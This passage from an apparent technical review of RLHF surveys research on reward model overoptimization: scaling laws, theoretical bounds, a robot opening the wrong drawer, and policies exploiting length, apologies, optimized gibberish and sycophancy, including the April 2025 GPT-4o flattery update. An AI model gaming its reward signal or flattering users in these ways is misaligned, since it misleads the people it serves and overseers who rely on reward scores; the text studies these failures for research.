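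By the same theory, a hundred times as many labels would justify only about 4.6 more nats of KL divergence. The experiments added comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt, so the pattern might differ for a developer who collects more labels on the same prompts.

### Policy size, KL penalties and comparing methods

Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one exploited the reward model about as fast as the smaller one. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the difference between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. The larger policy gained less from optimization, but it started from a higher score. With only two sizes, this is weak evidence of a general rule.

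Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty. With a penalty, the policy reached a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence, but its gold score at that divergence didn't measurably improve. The penalty made the gold score level off sooner, much as stopping training early would have. They warn that this result could depend heavily on the training settings. By contrast, Lambert (2025), in the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes that a stronger penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL divergence.

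Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence from the starting policy than best-of-n for the same improvement. Best-of-n searches close to the starting policy, whereas each step of reinforcement learning builds on the last, so changes accumulate, including some that improve neither the proxy score nor the gold score. A KL divergence that is safe for one method is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for the other. The two methods' gold scores were much more alike when compared at the same proxy score instead of the same KL divergence, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

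### What a gold model leaves out

A gold reward model also makes errors. Gao and colleagues print the best-of-n answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the proxy picked "A sponge", the correct answer, which had a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. With n = 30,000, it picked an answer describing a pothole as a structural vulnerability, and the gold score was 0.55, higher than for the correct answer.

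The experiment leaves out any difference between the labels and people's considered judgment. If the gold model has learned to score confident falsehoods highly, a policy that produces more of them will appear to improve. The labels were also free of noise. The proxies and the gold model had the same GPT-3 architecture, so they may share errors that a person would catch. The experiment does not cover policies that can deliberately manipulate the proxy.

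The rise and fall is probably real, since Stiennon and colleagues found it with people, and version 12 of Meta's chat characters looks like a case of it with users. The numbers are less certain, because an experiment with a gold model can't measure α and β for human judgment, so a developer can't use the formulas to decide when to stop optimizing.

### Training on the labels directly

Many developers now skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) and related methods train the policy directly on the labelled pairs, making the chosen output more probable relative to the rejected one. The policy's probabilities imply a score for each output, equal to the KL coefficient times log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

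In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall with methods that train a policy without a separate reward model. They used three such methods, at seven strengths of the KL constraint, to train models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries, and had GPT-4 compare the results with the summaries in the dataset. When the constraint was loose, models often did best after seeing only a quarter of the training data and then got worse.

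Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fit these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fit about equally well. So the data support a win rate that rises and then falls with distance, but don't show which formula is right.

Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to outputs that don't appear in any label. Suppose a prompt has three possible outputs, and the data contain one label preferring the first to the second and one preferring the second to the first. A policy that splits its probability evenly between the first two fits these labels as well as possible, but so does a policy that always produces the third, which nobody has judged. In a small simulated task, all three methods moved probability to such outputs.

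The smallest model overoptimized the most, and the largest showed little or no decline under one of the methods. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) compares this with Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size hardly mattered. The results may be compatible, because in direct methods one network serves as both policy and reward model. A larger policy is therefore also a larger reward model, and Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models help.

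*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) reports that reweighting the training data can keep the policy much closer to its starting point and avoid the decline in its gold reward model score. Other work extends Gao and colleagues' formula to repeated rounds of labelling.

### Judges that reason before they choose

Some AI judges used as reward models write out their reasoning before choosing between two outputs. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested whether the reasoning makes a judge better to train against.

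The task was creative writing. The gold model, with 32 billion parameters, learned from 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to predict which story in each pair had received more votes. It was right on 79% of new pairs. It then labelled pairs of stories for training judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Some judges answered immediately, and others reasoned first. The researchers used each judge to train a policy, which kept generating new pairs of stories for the judge to compare.

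The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often at every size. But the policies trained against them reached a lower peak in seven of eight matched comparisons, and the average difference across all eight was 126 Elo points. On the usual Elo scale, a gap of that size means the other policy's story would win about 67% of the time. Five of the eight differences were clearly larger than the uncertainty in the ratings. Policies trained against reasoning judges also lost more of their gains after the peak, 130 points compared with 60.

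Even among versions of the same reasoning judge, accuracy did not reliably predict how good the trained policy would be. A version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%. In another run, the policy trained against a reasoning judge peaked at 803 points and then fell to 501. By that stage, the policy trained against a much less accurate, untrained version of the same judge had reached 542.

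Larger policies also peaked earlier when they trained against a reasoning judge. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter one around step 320, while the smaller ones were still near their best at the end, around step 460. This differs from what Gao and colleagues found, but they measured distance in KL divergence rather than training steps.

These results don't prove that reasoning itself is harmful. The researchers trained the reasoning judges with reinforcement learning and the others by showing them the correct answers, so the training method could explain the difference. The gold model also answered without reasoning and came from the same model family, so it may have shared the preferences of the non-reasoning judges. When a different, larger language model compared 80 pairs of stories, it chose the policy trained without reasoning in 42 of them,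 which is close to an even split.

There are also signs that the policies had begun to exploit the gold model. In one of the settings where the judge without reasoning won, 94% of its policy's stories at the peak began with the same line. The gold model compared two stories at a time, so it could not detect the repetition, but a person who read ten of the stories would notice it.

### When success rises and so does a failure

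The studies so far test for a fall in average quality. *CriticHack* describes a failure that can grow while average performance improves. In its experiment, a simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. A reward model called Robometer scored each attempt from camera images, and the researchers trained the robot's policy to raise that score. For comparison, they trained other policies on the simulator's record of whether the robot had completed the task. They then ran the trained policies on a physical robot.

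| Reward used in training | Success in simulation | Wrong drawer in simulation | Wrong drawer on the physical robot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record | +13.9 points | +1.6 points | 10.0% |
| Robometer with corrected images | +14.1 points | +1.9 points | 10.8% |

With Robometer, the robot got better at opening the right drawer but also opened the wrong one much more often. A plot of success against the amount of optimization would have shown the improvement but not the increase in wrong openings.

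The starting policy's scores show the cause. Successful attempts averaged 0.64, and attempts that opened the wrong drawer averaged 0.61. Most other failures made little progress and scored low, so the average over all attempts was only 0.32. Light optimization makes any outcome more common if its average score is above the overall average, so successes and wrong-drawer attempts both became more common, while low-scoring failures became rarer. The low-scoring failures also made Robometer look accurate. It ranked a success above a failure 85% of the time, but above an attempt on the wrong drawer only 54% of the time.

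Developers can therefore test for the problem before training, by sampling the starting policy and comparing average scores for each kind of outcome. The researchers tried this on a second task, in which the robot had to stack a red cube and ignore a decoy. The policy picked a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy competed directly with stacking the right cube. They predicted that the failure would grow in one of three arrangements. In that arrangement, the share of attempts that stacked the decoy rose from 20% to 69%, while in the other two it fell to zero.

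As optimization gets stronger, the highest scores matter more than the averages. In one set of drawer experiments, attempts on the wrong drawer received the highest scores, and success fell as optimization increasingly selected those attempts. This familiar decline can follow a stage in which successes and wrong-drawer attempts both become more common.

To make the corrected images in the last row of the table, the researchers put every object that the instruction did not mention back in its original place in the simulator after each attempt, then rendered the images again. Robometer scored these new images, so opening the wrong drawer earned no reward. The fix needs no labels, but it does need a simulator during training. Gentler optimization could not replace this fix, because attempts on the wrong drawer increased with KL divergence at every checkpoint the researchers measured.

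## When staying close to the training data prevents the failure

Light optimization improved the Reddit summaries, but even light optimization made the robot open the wrong drawer more often. Staying close to the reference policy therefore prevents the failure only in some cases. Several teams have tried to prove which ones, and their answers depend heavily on what they require of a proxy.

### A proxy that is safe for every policy

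Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if one policy can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. Raising the average score on an unhackable proxy could never lower the average true reward, whatever method developers used.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot follows a fixed plan. It can miss the gain of 1 from cleaning the kitchen, but it can't rank a worse plan above a better one.

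This changes once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, and another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time. The proxy ranks the first policy higher, 1 to 0.9, but the true reward ranks the second higher, 1.9 to 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that if every random policy is allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy.

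A policy's average score is the sum of its outputs' scores weighted by their probabilities, and its average true reward is weighted the same way. Unless the two rewards agree on every mixture of outputs, a small shift in probability between outputs can raise one average and lower the other. Language models sample their outputs at random, so this applies to them.

Limiting the KL divergence doesn't help, because small shifts are enough to cause the failure. The theorem covers any set of policies that includes all slight variations on some policy, and the policies within a given KL divergence of a language model form such a set. It also covers the set of all policies that are nearly optimal according to the proxy.

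Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable" and recommend testing the resulting policy before deploying it. But they say their definition is arguably too strict, because under it a proxy counts as hackable even if the damage is tiny or optimization would never lead from the better policy to the worse one.

### Doing better than the reference policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, make a much weaker assumption. The proxy and the true reward must have a positive correlation, r, on the reference policy's behaviour, but they can differ by any amount elsewhere. Under their definition, reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy produces a policy with less true reward than the reference policy.

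One example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true goal is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, a higher average speed usually means shorter commutes. But a policy that optimizes speed learns to block the on-ramps, so that cars already on the highway move freely while those on the ramps wait forever.

Under this definition, developers can prove something useful about staying close. For any policy that never does anything the reference policy would never do,

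true gain / σ_true ≥ (1/r) · [ score gain / σ_score − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ]

Both gains are relative to the reference policy, and each σ is a standard deviation over the reference policy's behaviour. The last term is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. It depends on the chi-squared divergence, χ², which is the average of π(y)/π_ref(y) over the optimized policy's outputs, minus 1. The penalty is zero when the correlation is perfect. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the largest gain that can be guaranteed at a given distance shrinks as r falls, even though the factor 1/r grows.

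The proof starts by rescaling both rewards to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the reference policy's outputs. Let g be the rescaled score minus r times the rescaled true reward. On those outputs, g has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 − r². The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that a change of policy can raise the average of g by at most its standard deviation times √χ². Any rise in the rescaled score beyond that must come from an increase in true reward.

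The earlier best-of-n example shows how cautious this guarantee is. Half of the score's variance in that example was noise, so r is 0.71. The chi-squared divergence for best-of-n is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). The refined guarantee in the fourth column comes from *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026), which works out the worst true reward that has the given correlation with the proxy.

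| Outputs sampled | √χ² | Guaranteed true gain | Refined guarantee | Actual true gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 7.0 | −3.5 | −2.9 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 22.3 | −17.8 | −13.3 | 2.3 |

Both guaranteed gains peak at three or four samples and are no longer positive after twelve, while the true gain keeps growing. The gap arises because the guarantees have to cover the worst error with that correlation, and independent noise is far from the worst. The refinement doesn't extend the safe range either, because both formulas reach zero when the rescaled score gain equals √((1 − r²) · χ²). Guaranteeing any improvement at best-of-1,000 would require a correlation of about 0.99.

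Liu, Sun and Zheng also train policies directly against the worst-case reward. In five simulated environments, these policies did better in the worst case than policies trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method. Neither approach protects against behaviour that the reference policy never shows, because a correlation measured on the reference policy contains no information about such behaviour. A language model gives nearly every text some probability, so the formula usually still applies, but χ² becomes enormous if training makes a very unlikely text common.

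### Why chi-squared, and why visited states

KL divergence is much less sensitive than chi-squared divergence to rare outputs. In the earlier example, with a KL penalty coefficient of 0.25, an overrated output that was originally one in a million made up 14% of the policy's outputs. That policy's KL divergence from the reference is only 1.5 nats, about the same as best-of-12's, but its chi-squared divergence is 19,600, compared with 5.3 for best-of-12. When an output becomes a thousand times more likely, its new probability is multiplied by the logarithm of a thousand, about 7, in the KL divergence and by roughly a thousand in the chi-squared divergence.

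Laidlaw and colleagues also measure distance differently from ordinary RLHF, which compares the actions two policies would take in the same situation. Their measure compares how often each policy reaches each situation and takes each action there, because small changes in action can add up. In their simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference in its actions, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. They prove that almost none of the penalties that compare only actions can guarantee an improvement in general.

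For a chatbot that writes one reply to one prompt, the two ways of measuring distance are equivalent. They differ in longer conversations and for agents that use tools, because earlier actions then affect the policy's later inputs.

The experiments covered five tasks: traffic, insulin, a pandemic simulator, a small grid world, and RLHF. The pandemic simulator's proxy left out the political damage from lockdowns. In the grid world, a robot gets extra reward for standing where all the tomatoes look watered. In the RLHF task, a gold reward model supplied the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, in thousands for traffic and insulin.

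| Task | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on visited states and actions | Trained on true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

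Without a penalty, every policy ended up worse than the reference. Policies trained with the chi-squared penalty beat the reference in all five tasks, whereas the KL penalty on actions barely helped in the pandemic task and slightly hurt performance in the insulin task. The evidence for chi-squared in RLHF is weak, because the difference of 0.13 is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.27 across the KL runs.

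All these results use the best of several penalty strengths. Choosing it requires the true reward, which developers don't have. The theory suggests a value, σ_score · √(1 − r²), but Laidlaw and colleagues also tried far weaker penalties, down to a ten-thousandth of σ_score for RLHF. With those, training no longer maximizes the proven bound.

### Falling short of the best policy

Beating the reference policy is a low standard. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, compare the trained policy with the one developers would get by optimizing the true reward under the same KL penalty. They prove that

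shortfall ≤ (1/2β) · coverage factor · variance of the reward model's error

where β is the penalty coefficient and the shortfall includes the cost of the penalty. The variance is over the distribution that the labelled outputs came from. The coverage factor is the largest ratio between an output's probability under an optimized policy and its probability in that distribution. (The optimized policies in question are those for the learned reward, the true reward and every mixture of the two.)

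In the earlier example, the reward model overrates a one-in-a-million output by 5 points and scores every other output correctly, so the variance of its error is only 0.000025. But at β = 0.25 the coverage factor is 140,000, and the bound on the shortfall is 7. The actual shortfall is about 0.66, of which 0.28 is lost quality and the rest is the penalty for moving without any benefit.

Lowering β therefore has a drawback as well as a benefit. In a simplified model of neural reward learning, Higuchi and colleagues derive a range of acceptable values for β. Below that range, errors in the fitted reward outweigh the gain from stronger optimization. The range narrows when developers use an imperfect proxy to decide which training examples should count most.

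### Errors with heavy tails

The correlation and the variance are averages, so they reveal little about how large the rare errors are. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that the size of these errors can determine whether a KL penalty works at all. They write the score as true value plus error, and distinguish light-tailed errors from heavy-tailed ones, for which the chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Normally distributed errors are light-tailed, while an error that exceeds t with probability 1/t² is heavy-tailed.

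Suppose first that the error is light-tailed and independent of true value, and that true value has a light tail but no upper limit. Then weakening the KL penalty enough makes true value arbitrarily high. In the example where value and error are both standard normal, the best policy has an average true value of 1/β, which is 1 at β = 1, 2 at β = 0.5 and 10 at β = 0.1. As with best-of-n, this is half the average score.

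Now suppose that errors above t have probability 1/t², for t of at least 1. Under the reference policy, an error above one million has a probability of one in a trillion. A policy can raise this to 1 in 100,000 and leave everything else in proportion. This adds at least about 0.00001 × 1,000,000 = 10 to the average score. The cost is

0.00001 · log(0.00001 / 0.000000000001) − 0.00001 ≈ 0.00015 nats

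The second term comes from the slight fall in the probability of all other outputs. If the error were standard normal, raising its average by 10 would take at least 50 nats of KL divergence.

The policy can do even better with rarer errors. Raising the chance of an error above one billion to 1 in 100 million also adds at least 10 to the average score, at a KL divergence of about 0.0000002 nats. There is no limit to this, so a policy can reach any average score while its KL divergence from the reference is practically zero. If the error is independent of true value, the outputs with huge errors are no better than average, and true value doesn't rise at all. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. Keeping only outputs above a very high score, with no KL penalty, has a similar effect when the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than that of true value, because a very high score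 is then nearly always due to one huge error.

This particular trick would show up in the chi-squared divergence, which is about 100 in both versions, the square of the guaranteed gain. Looking for rarer errors therefore doesn't reduce the divergence needed for that gain. But if errors above t had probability 1/t^1.5, the same trick would work against chi-squared too. Laidlaw and colleagues' bound doesn't apply to such errors because it assumes finite standard deviations.

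Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, take this further with Rényi divergences, a family of distances that includes KL as a limiting case and log(1 + χ²) as a member. They prove that if a Rényi divergence of higher order than KL is limited, the average score can't grow without limit for some heavy tails, such as those that fall like exp(−√t). The proof doesn't cover heavier tails, such as 1/t², or guarantee that true value rises. In their experiments, higher-order penalties reduced extreme scores and kept the proxy closer to a gold reward model than a KL penalty did.

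### Are real reward models like this?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They gave both 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and gave the larger one 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The larger model's scores for the chat model's texts looked roughly normally distributed, and so did the smaller model's scores for random tokens. The distribution of the larger model's scores for random tokens was ambiguous.

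They also searched for texts that the larger model would score very highly. The best one they found was so improbable under the chat model that a policy producing it 1% of the time would be 13 nats from the chat model. That policy would raise the average score by less than 0.03, while best-of-n sampling raises it far more at the same distance.

These two reward models looked light-tailed, which suggests that their errors are too. But the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, and two models are a small sample. A developer can rule out heavy tails by capping the score. This is harmless if very high scores never reflect true value, but it creates a new error if true value has a heavy tail. For example, a trading system with capped rewards would ignore the largest gains and losses.

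Light tails help only if the error is also independent of true value, and there is good reason to doubt that it is. Gao and colleagues found that quality falls under heavy optimization. Light-tailed, independent errors wouldn't cause a lasting fall, so if reward models are light-tailed, their errors probably depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the features that earn a text an undeserved score may also make it worse. Padding would be a simple example. They also mention that the fall could have happened because OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open ones.

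Weaker assumptions that sound reasonable aren't enough. Suppose true value is standard normal, and the score is exact for outputs with a true value above 1 or below −1. Outputs in between get normal noise with a variance of 4. The error then averages zero at every level of true value and is never heavy-tailed. But the highest scores nearly all go to mediocre outputs with lucky noise, so extreme selection never gets the average true value above 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but it is 1, since the better of the mediocre outputs still have the best chance of a very high score.)

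Even with independence and light tails, the theorem describes only what happens eventually. The earlier example with 1% unfamiliar outputs meets both conditions, yet true value falls after best-of-100. It eventually rises again, but returning to its best-of-100 level would take billions of samples per prompt.

### When the proxy leaves something out

A proxy's errors can depend on quality in a particularly harmful way if the proxy omits something people value. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a system that can trade off several valued attributes but whose objective includes only some of them.

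Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of all four. Users' attention and the space on the page are limited, so the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement.

Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 2 each and diversity and well-being at 6.8 each, for a total of 17.6. Optimizing the proxy first raises the total to a peak of 20, when all four attributes are at 5, and then lowers it. At the end, revenue and engagement are at 7.1 each, diversity and well-being are at zero, and the total is 14.1. The proxy rises throughout, from 4 to 14.1.

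Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimization of such a proxy settles at some point, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. For true value to become arbitrarily low, they need several assumptions:

- More of any attribute is always better, and always uses more of the limited resources.
- Gains in one attribute eventually stop being worth the losses in others, for example because of diminishing returns.
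- At least one omitted attribute can fall very far.
- The system keeps optimizing until the proxy is as high as it can get.

A summary with a limit of 48 tokens fits the assumption of limited resources well, since every word about one thing leaves less room for another. A learned reward model fits less closely, because it may give an attribute too little weight without ignoring it, and a KL penalty stops optimization before it is complete.

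Staying close to the starting point helps here too. If the proxy includes the attributes for which a given amount of resources would currently add the most value, and the system reduces the others only to raise these, then every gain in the proxy near the starting point is also a true gain. In the recommender example, revenue and engagement were scarce at first, so emphasizing them was right until all four attributes reached 5. The proxy alone does not show when this point has passed. If the system could leave the omitted attributes unchanged, gains in the proxy would always be true gains, but this requires a way to protect attributes that nobody has listed.

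### Why RLHF usually works anyway

Despite all these ways to fail, RLHF has produced models people prefer. Even Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that developers had usually been able to avoid reward hacking with some care. This is consistent with the proofs, which show that failure is possible under certain conditions but not how common those conditions are.

The KL penalty can't be the whole explanation. Kwa and colleagues' result rules out that explanation for heavy-tailed errors, and some successful training runs have used little or no penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives recent large-scale examples with no penalty, though their rewards came from rules rather than a learned model. It describes the penalty as a last-resort hedge that limits the damage from a flawed proxy but doesn't repair the proxy.

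The success may be because the score and true value stay well correlated over the distance policies actually move. Policies can stay fairly close to the training data without an explicit penalty if training is short. Errors in that range may also be light-tailed and only weakly related to quality, in which case the policy gets a good part of the improvement predicted by the score, as in the noise example.

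The worst outputs may also be so rare that training never samples them. The path of training can matter in other ways. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that a bad output can slow progress even if its score is too low for the policy to favor it in the end. If the score is above the policy's current average, the policy may move towards that output and stall there.

Finally, the reward model may include most of what competes for space in an answer, so that optimization has little of value to drain.

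These explanations imply different outcomes under stronger optimization. If errors were light-tailed and independent of quality, true value would eventually rise without limit. If training fails to find the worst outputs, a more thorough search could suddenly make the outputs worse. In human evaluations, heavily optimized summaries got worse as the policy moved further from the reference policy. This fits best with a correlation that holds near the reference policy and then breaks down. In that case, RLHF works largely because developers stop in time, and they can't use the proofs to determine when to stop unless they know the correlation and the size of the rare errors.

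## Errors that trained models have exploited in practice

Developers often discover a reward model's errors only after a policy has started to exploit them. Some of the best-documented cases involve ordinary features of text, such as the length of an answer.

### Length and formatting

Other reward models share the bias towards length that Stiennon and colleagues found in theirs, because the answers raters prefer are often the longer ones.

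Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, examined reward models trained on three public sets of helpfulness labels. Much of the rise in score during RLHF came from longer outputs. The researchers also trained policies with a reward based only on length, and these achieved most of the improvement from ordinary RLHF. This suggests that the evaluations favoured length too.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports figures that can be used to estimate how much of an improvement was due to answer length alone. The researchers trained a language model with 3 billion parameters against a widely used open reward model, using four reinforcement learning algorithms. They tested the results on AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed reference model. The benchmark gives a raw win rate and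 a length-controlled one, which is a statistical estimate of what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. Before training, the two rates were nearly the same (15.8% and 15.5%), and the answers averaged 2,218 characters.

| Algorithm | Average length after training | Gain in raw win rate | Gain in length-controlled win rate | Share of the gain due to length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
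| ReMax | 2,916 | 9.3 points | 6.3 points | 32% |
| GRPO | 3,012 | 9.8 points | 7.2 points | 27% |
| RLOO | 3,174 | 10.2 points | 6.4 points | 37% |
| REINFORCE++ | 3,252 | 10.6 points | 5.9 points | 44% |

REINFORCE++ has the highest raw win rate of the four algorithms but the lowest length-controlled one, so a developer who chose by raw win rate would pick the wrong algorithm. For a model with 8 billion parameters, whose answers lengthened less, length accounted for 28–34% of the gain. On a second benchmark, MT-Bench, none of the four algorithms improved the smaller model's score.

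These shares are rough because the correction treats extra length as worthless, although some of the added text may have been useful. The figures also measure an AI judge's choices rather than the reward model's scores, so they depend on how strongly that judge favors longer answers.

Reward models' preference for certain formatting can also be exploited. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) found that human evaluators, GPT-4 and leading reward models all favoured lists, bold text, links and emojis. The researchers also added pairs in which the formatted answer always won to a reward model's training data. Less than 1% of the data was enough to give the model a strong preference for the format, which both best-of-n sampling and further training then exploited.

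### Apologies

Huang and colleagues also describe a training run that collapsed because the reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing an apology. The policy picked up the pattern and kept apologizing.

The researchers don't identify which labels were responsible. One likely source is comparisons between answers to harmful requests, where the preferred answer is often a polite refusal that begins with "I'm sorry". If the rejected answers rarely contain apologies, the labels provide little evidence about whether the apology or the refusal made the answer better. The reward model can then give a high score to an apology in reply to a harmless question about cooking.

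A reward model's preference for apologies is also unusually easy to exploit because an apology fits into any answer. A policy can open every reply with the same apology, whereas inventing evidence may require it to learn something new for each subject. If an apology adds one point to the score and the KL penalty coefficient is 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of apologizing by about 22,000.

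People can recognize answers like these once they know what to look for. For 100 prompts, Huang and colleagues sorted a policy's responses by hand into normal ones and ones that exploited the reward model. They then fed the responses into a language model and compared its internal representations of them. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity was 0.75 among normal responses, 0.67 among exploitative ones, and 0.45 between the two groups. The representations therefore contained information that separates the two groups, at least for tricks that people had already noticed.

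### Meaningless text with a very high score

Good answers can be long or contain apologies, but Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, looked for errors on text that no rater would choose. They used reinforcement learning to search for meaningless strings that score highly, then tested eight strings per prompt on 100 prompts. One of the two reward models had ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. For comparison, they also scored strings of random tokens and GPT-5's answers to the same prompts.

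| Text | Average score, top-ranked reward model | Beat GPT-5's answer | Average score, second reward model | Beat GPT-5's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5's answers | 17.5 | – | 8.1 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | 0% | −7.9 | 1% |
| Optimized gibberish, first search | 33.6 | 97.6% | 16.9 | 97.9% |
| Optimized gibberish, second search | 43.8 | 100% | 14.8 | 92.9% |

The strings mix fragments of several languages and computer code, with a lot of repetition. One of them, offered as a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63. For the top-ranked model, the average difference in the last row is 26 points. According to the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap that large means that about four people in a trillion would prefer GPT-5's answer.

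The reward models' high scores for gibberish did not come from the labels, which compared readable answers and contained almost no information about how to score strings like these. The models do give most meaningless text a low score, as the random tokens show. In the second search against the top-ranked model, the strings had an average score of −18 before optimization, and only about 1% of them scored higher than GPT-5's answer, so a developer who tested the reward model on random gibberish would have concluded that it was safe.

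The high scores can also appear suddenly. In one set of strings, the first 1,792 tokens scored about 7, well below GPT-5's average. With 256 more tokens, the score jumped to over 30, which a developer could not have foreseen from the shorter strings.

This weakens Kwa and colleagues' evidence that reward models have light-tailed errors, because a search can find outputs that random sampling would almost never produce. Their own search found little, so reward models may differ, or the search may have been too weak.

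An ordinary training run would be unlikely to produce gibberish like this. Zhang and colleagues steered the search away from normal language and used no KL penalty. Suppose a string has 2,048 tokens, each with a probability of one in a thousand under the reference policy. A policy that always wrote it would be about 14,000 nats from the reference. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, the penalty would be 1,400 points, far more than the 26 points the gibberish gained. With the coefficient of 0.001 that Anthropic used in 2022, the penalty would be only 14 points, so the gibberish would still come out ahead. The main protection would then be that the policy never samples such a string.

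### When the raters really did prefer it

No rater would choose the gibberish, so that error is entirely the reward model's. Sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear, is harder to classify. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) analysed Anthropic's helpfulness labels to see which features of a response predicted that people would choose it. Agreement with the user's own views was among the strongest predictors. A reward model that rewards agreement has therefore learned a pattern that is really in the labels.

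The researchers then had people and reward models compare truthful responses with well-written sycophantic ones, which agreed with a user's misconception. Both usually preferred a truthful response that explained the mistake but sometimes chose the sycophantic one, and people became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. The reward model used for Claude 2, an Anthropic chatbot, scored the sycophantic response higher than a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. For the hardest misconceptions, it scored the sycophantic response higher than a correction with a detailed explanation about 45% of the time.

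Part of this error came from the raters, who did not want to be misinformed but could not tell which response was right, like the evaluators in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. The reward model also contributed. When Sharma and colleagues added an explicit request for truthful answers before the conversation, the same reward model selected truthful responses more often. It could apparently detect some of the false responses but, without that request, gave truth too little weight.

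A third possibility is that people know a response flatters them and like it anyway. Better information would not change their choice, but more time to think might, if they came to see the flattery as unhelpful. If they still preferred it, the developers would have to decide whether to give people what they prefer, and making the reward model more accurate would not settle that question.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

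On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong in unusual detail.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. Users can't rate every output during training, so this signal presumably came from a model that predicted their ratings, though OpenAI doesn't say so. The update also changed how memory was used and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward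 signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believes the thumbs data probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

A modest change in the weights can do this. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the primary signal but 1.5 points higher on the thumbs signal.

| Weight of primary signal | Weight of thumbs signal | Flattering answer's advantage | Effect on the odds of flattery at β = 0.1 |
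| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.25 | divided by 12 |
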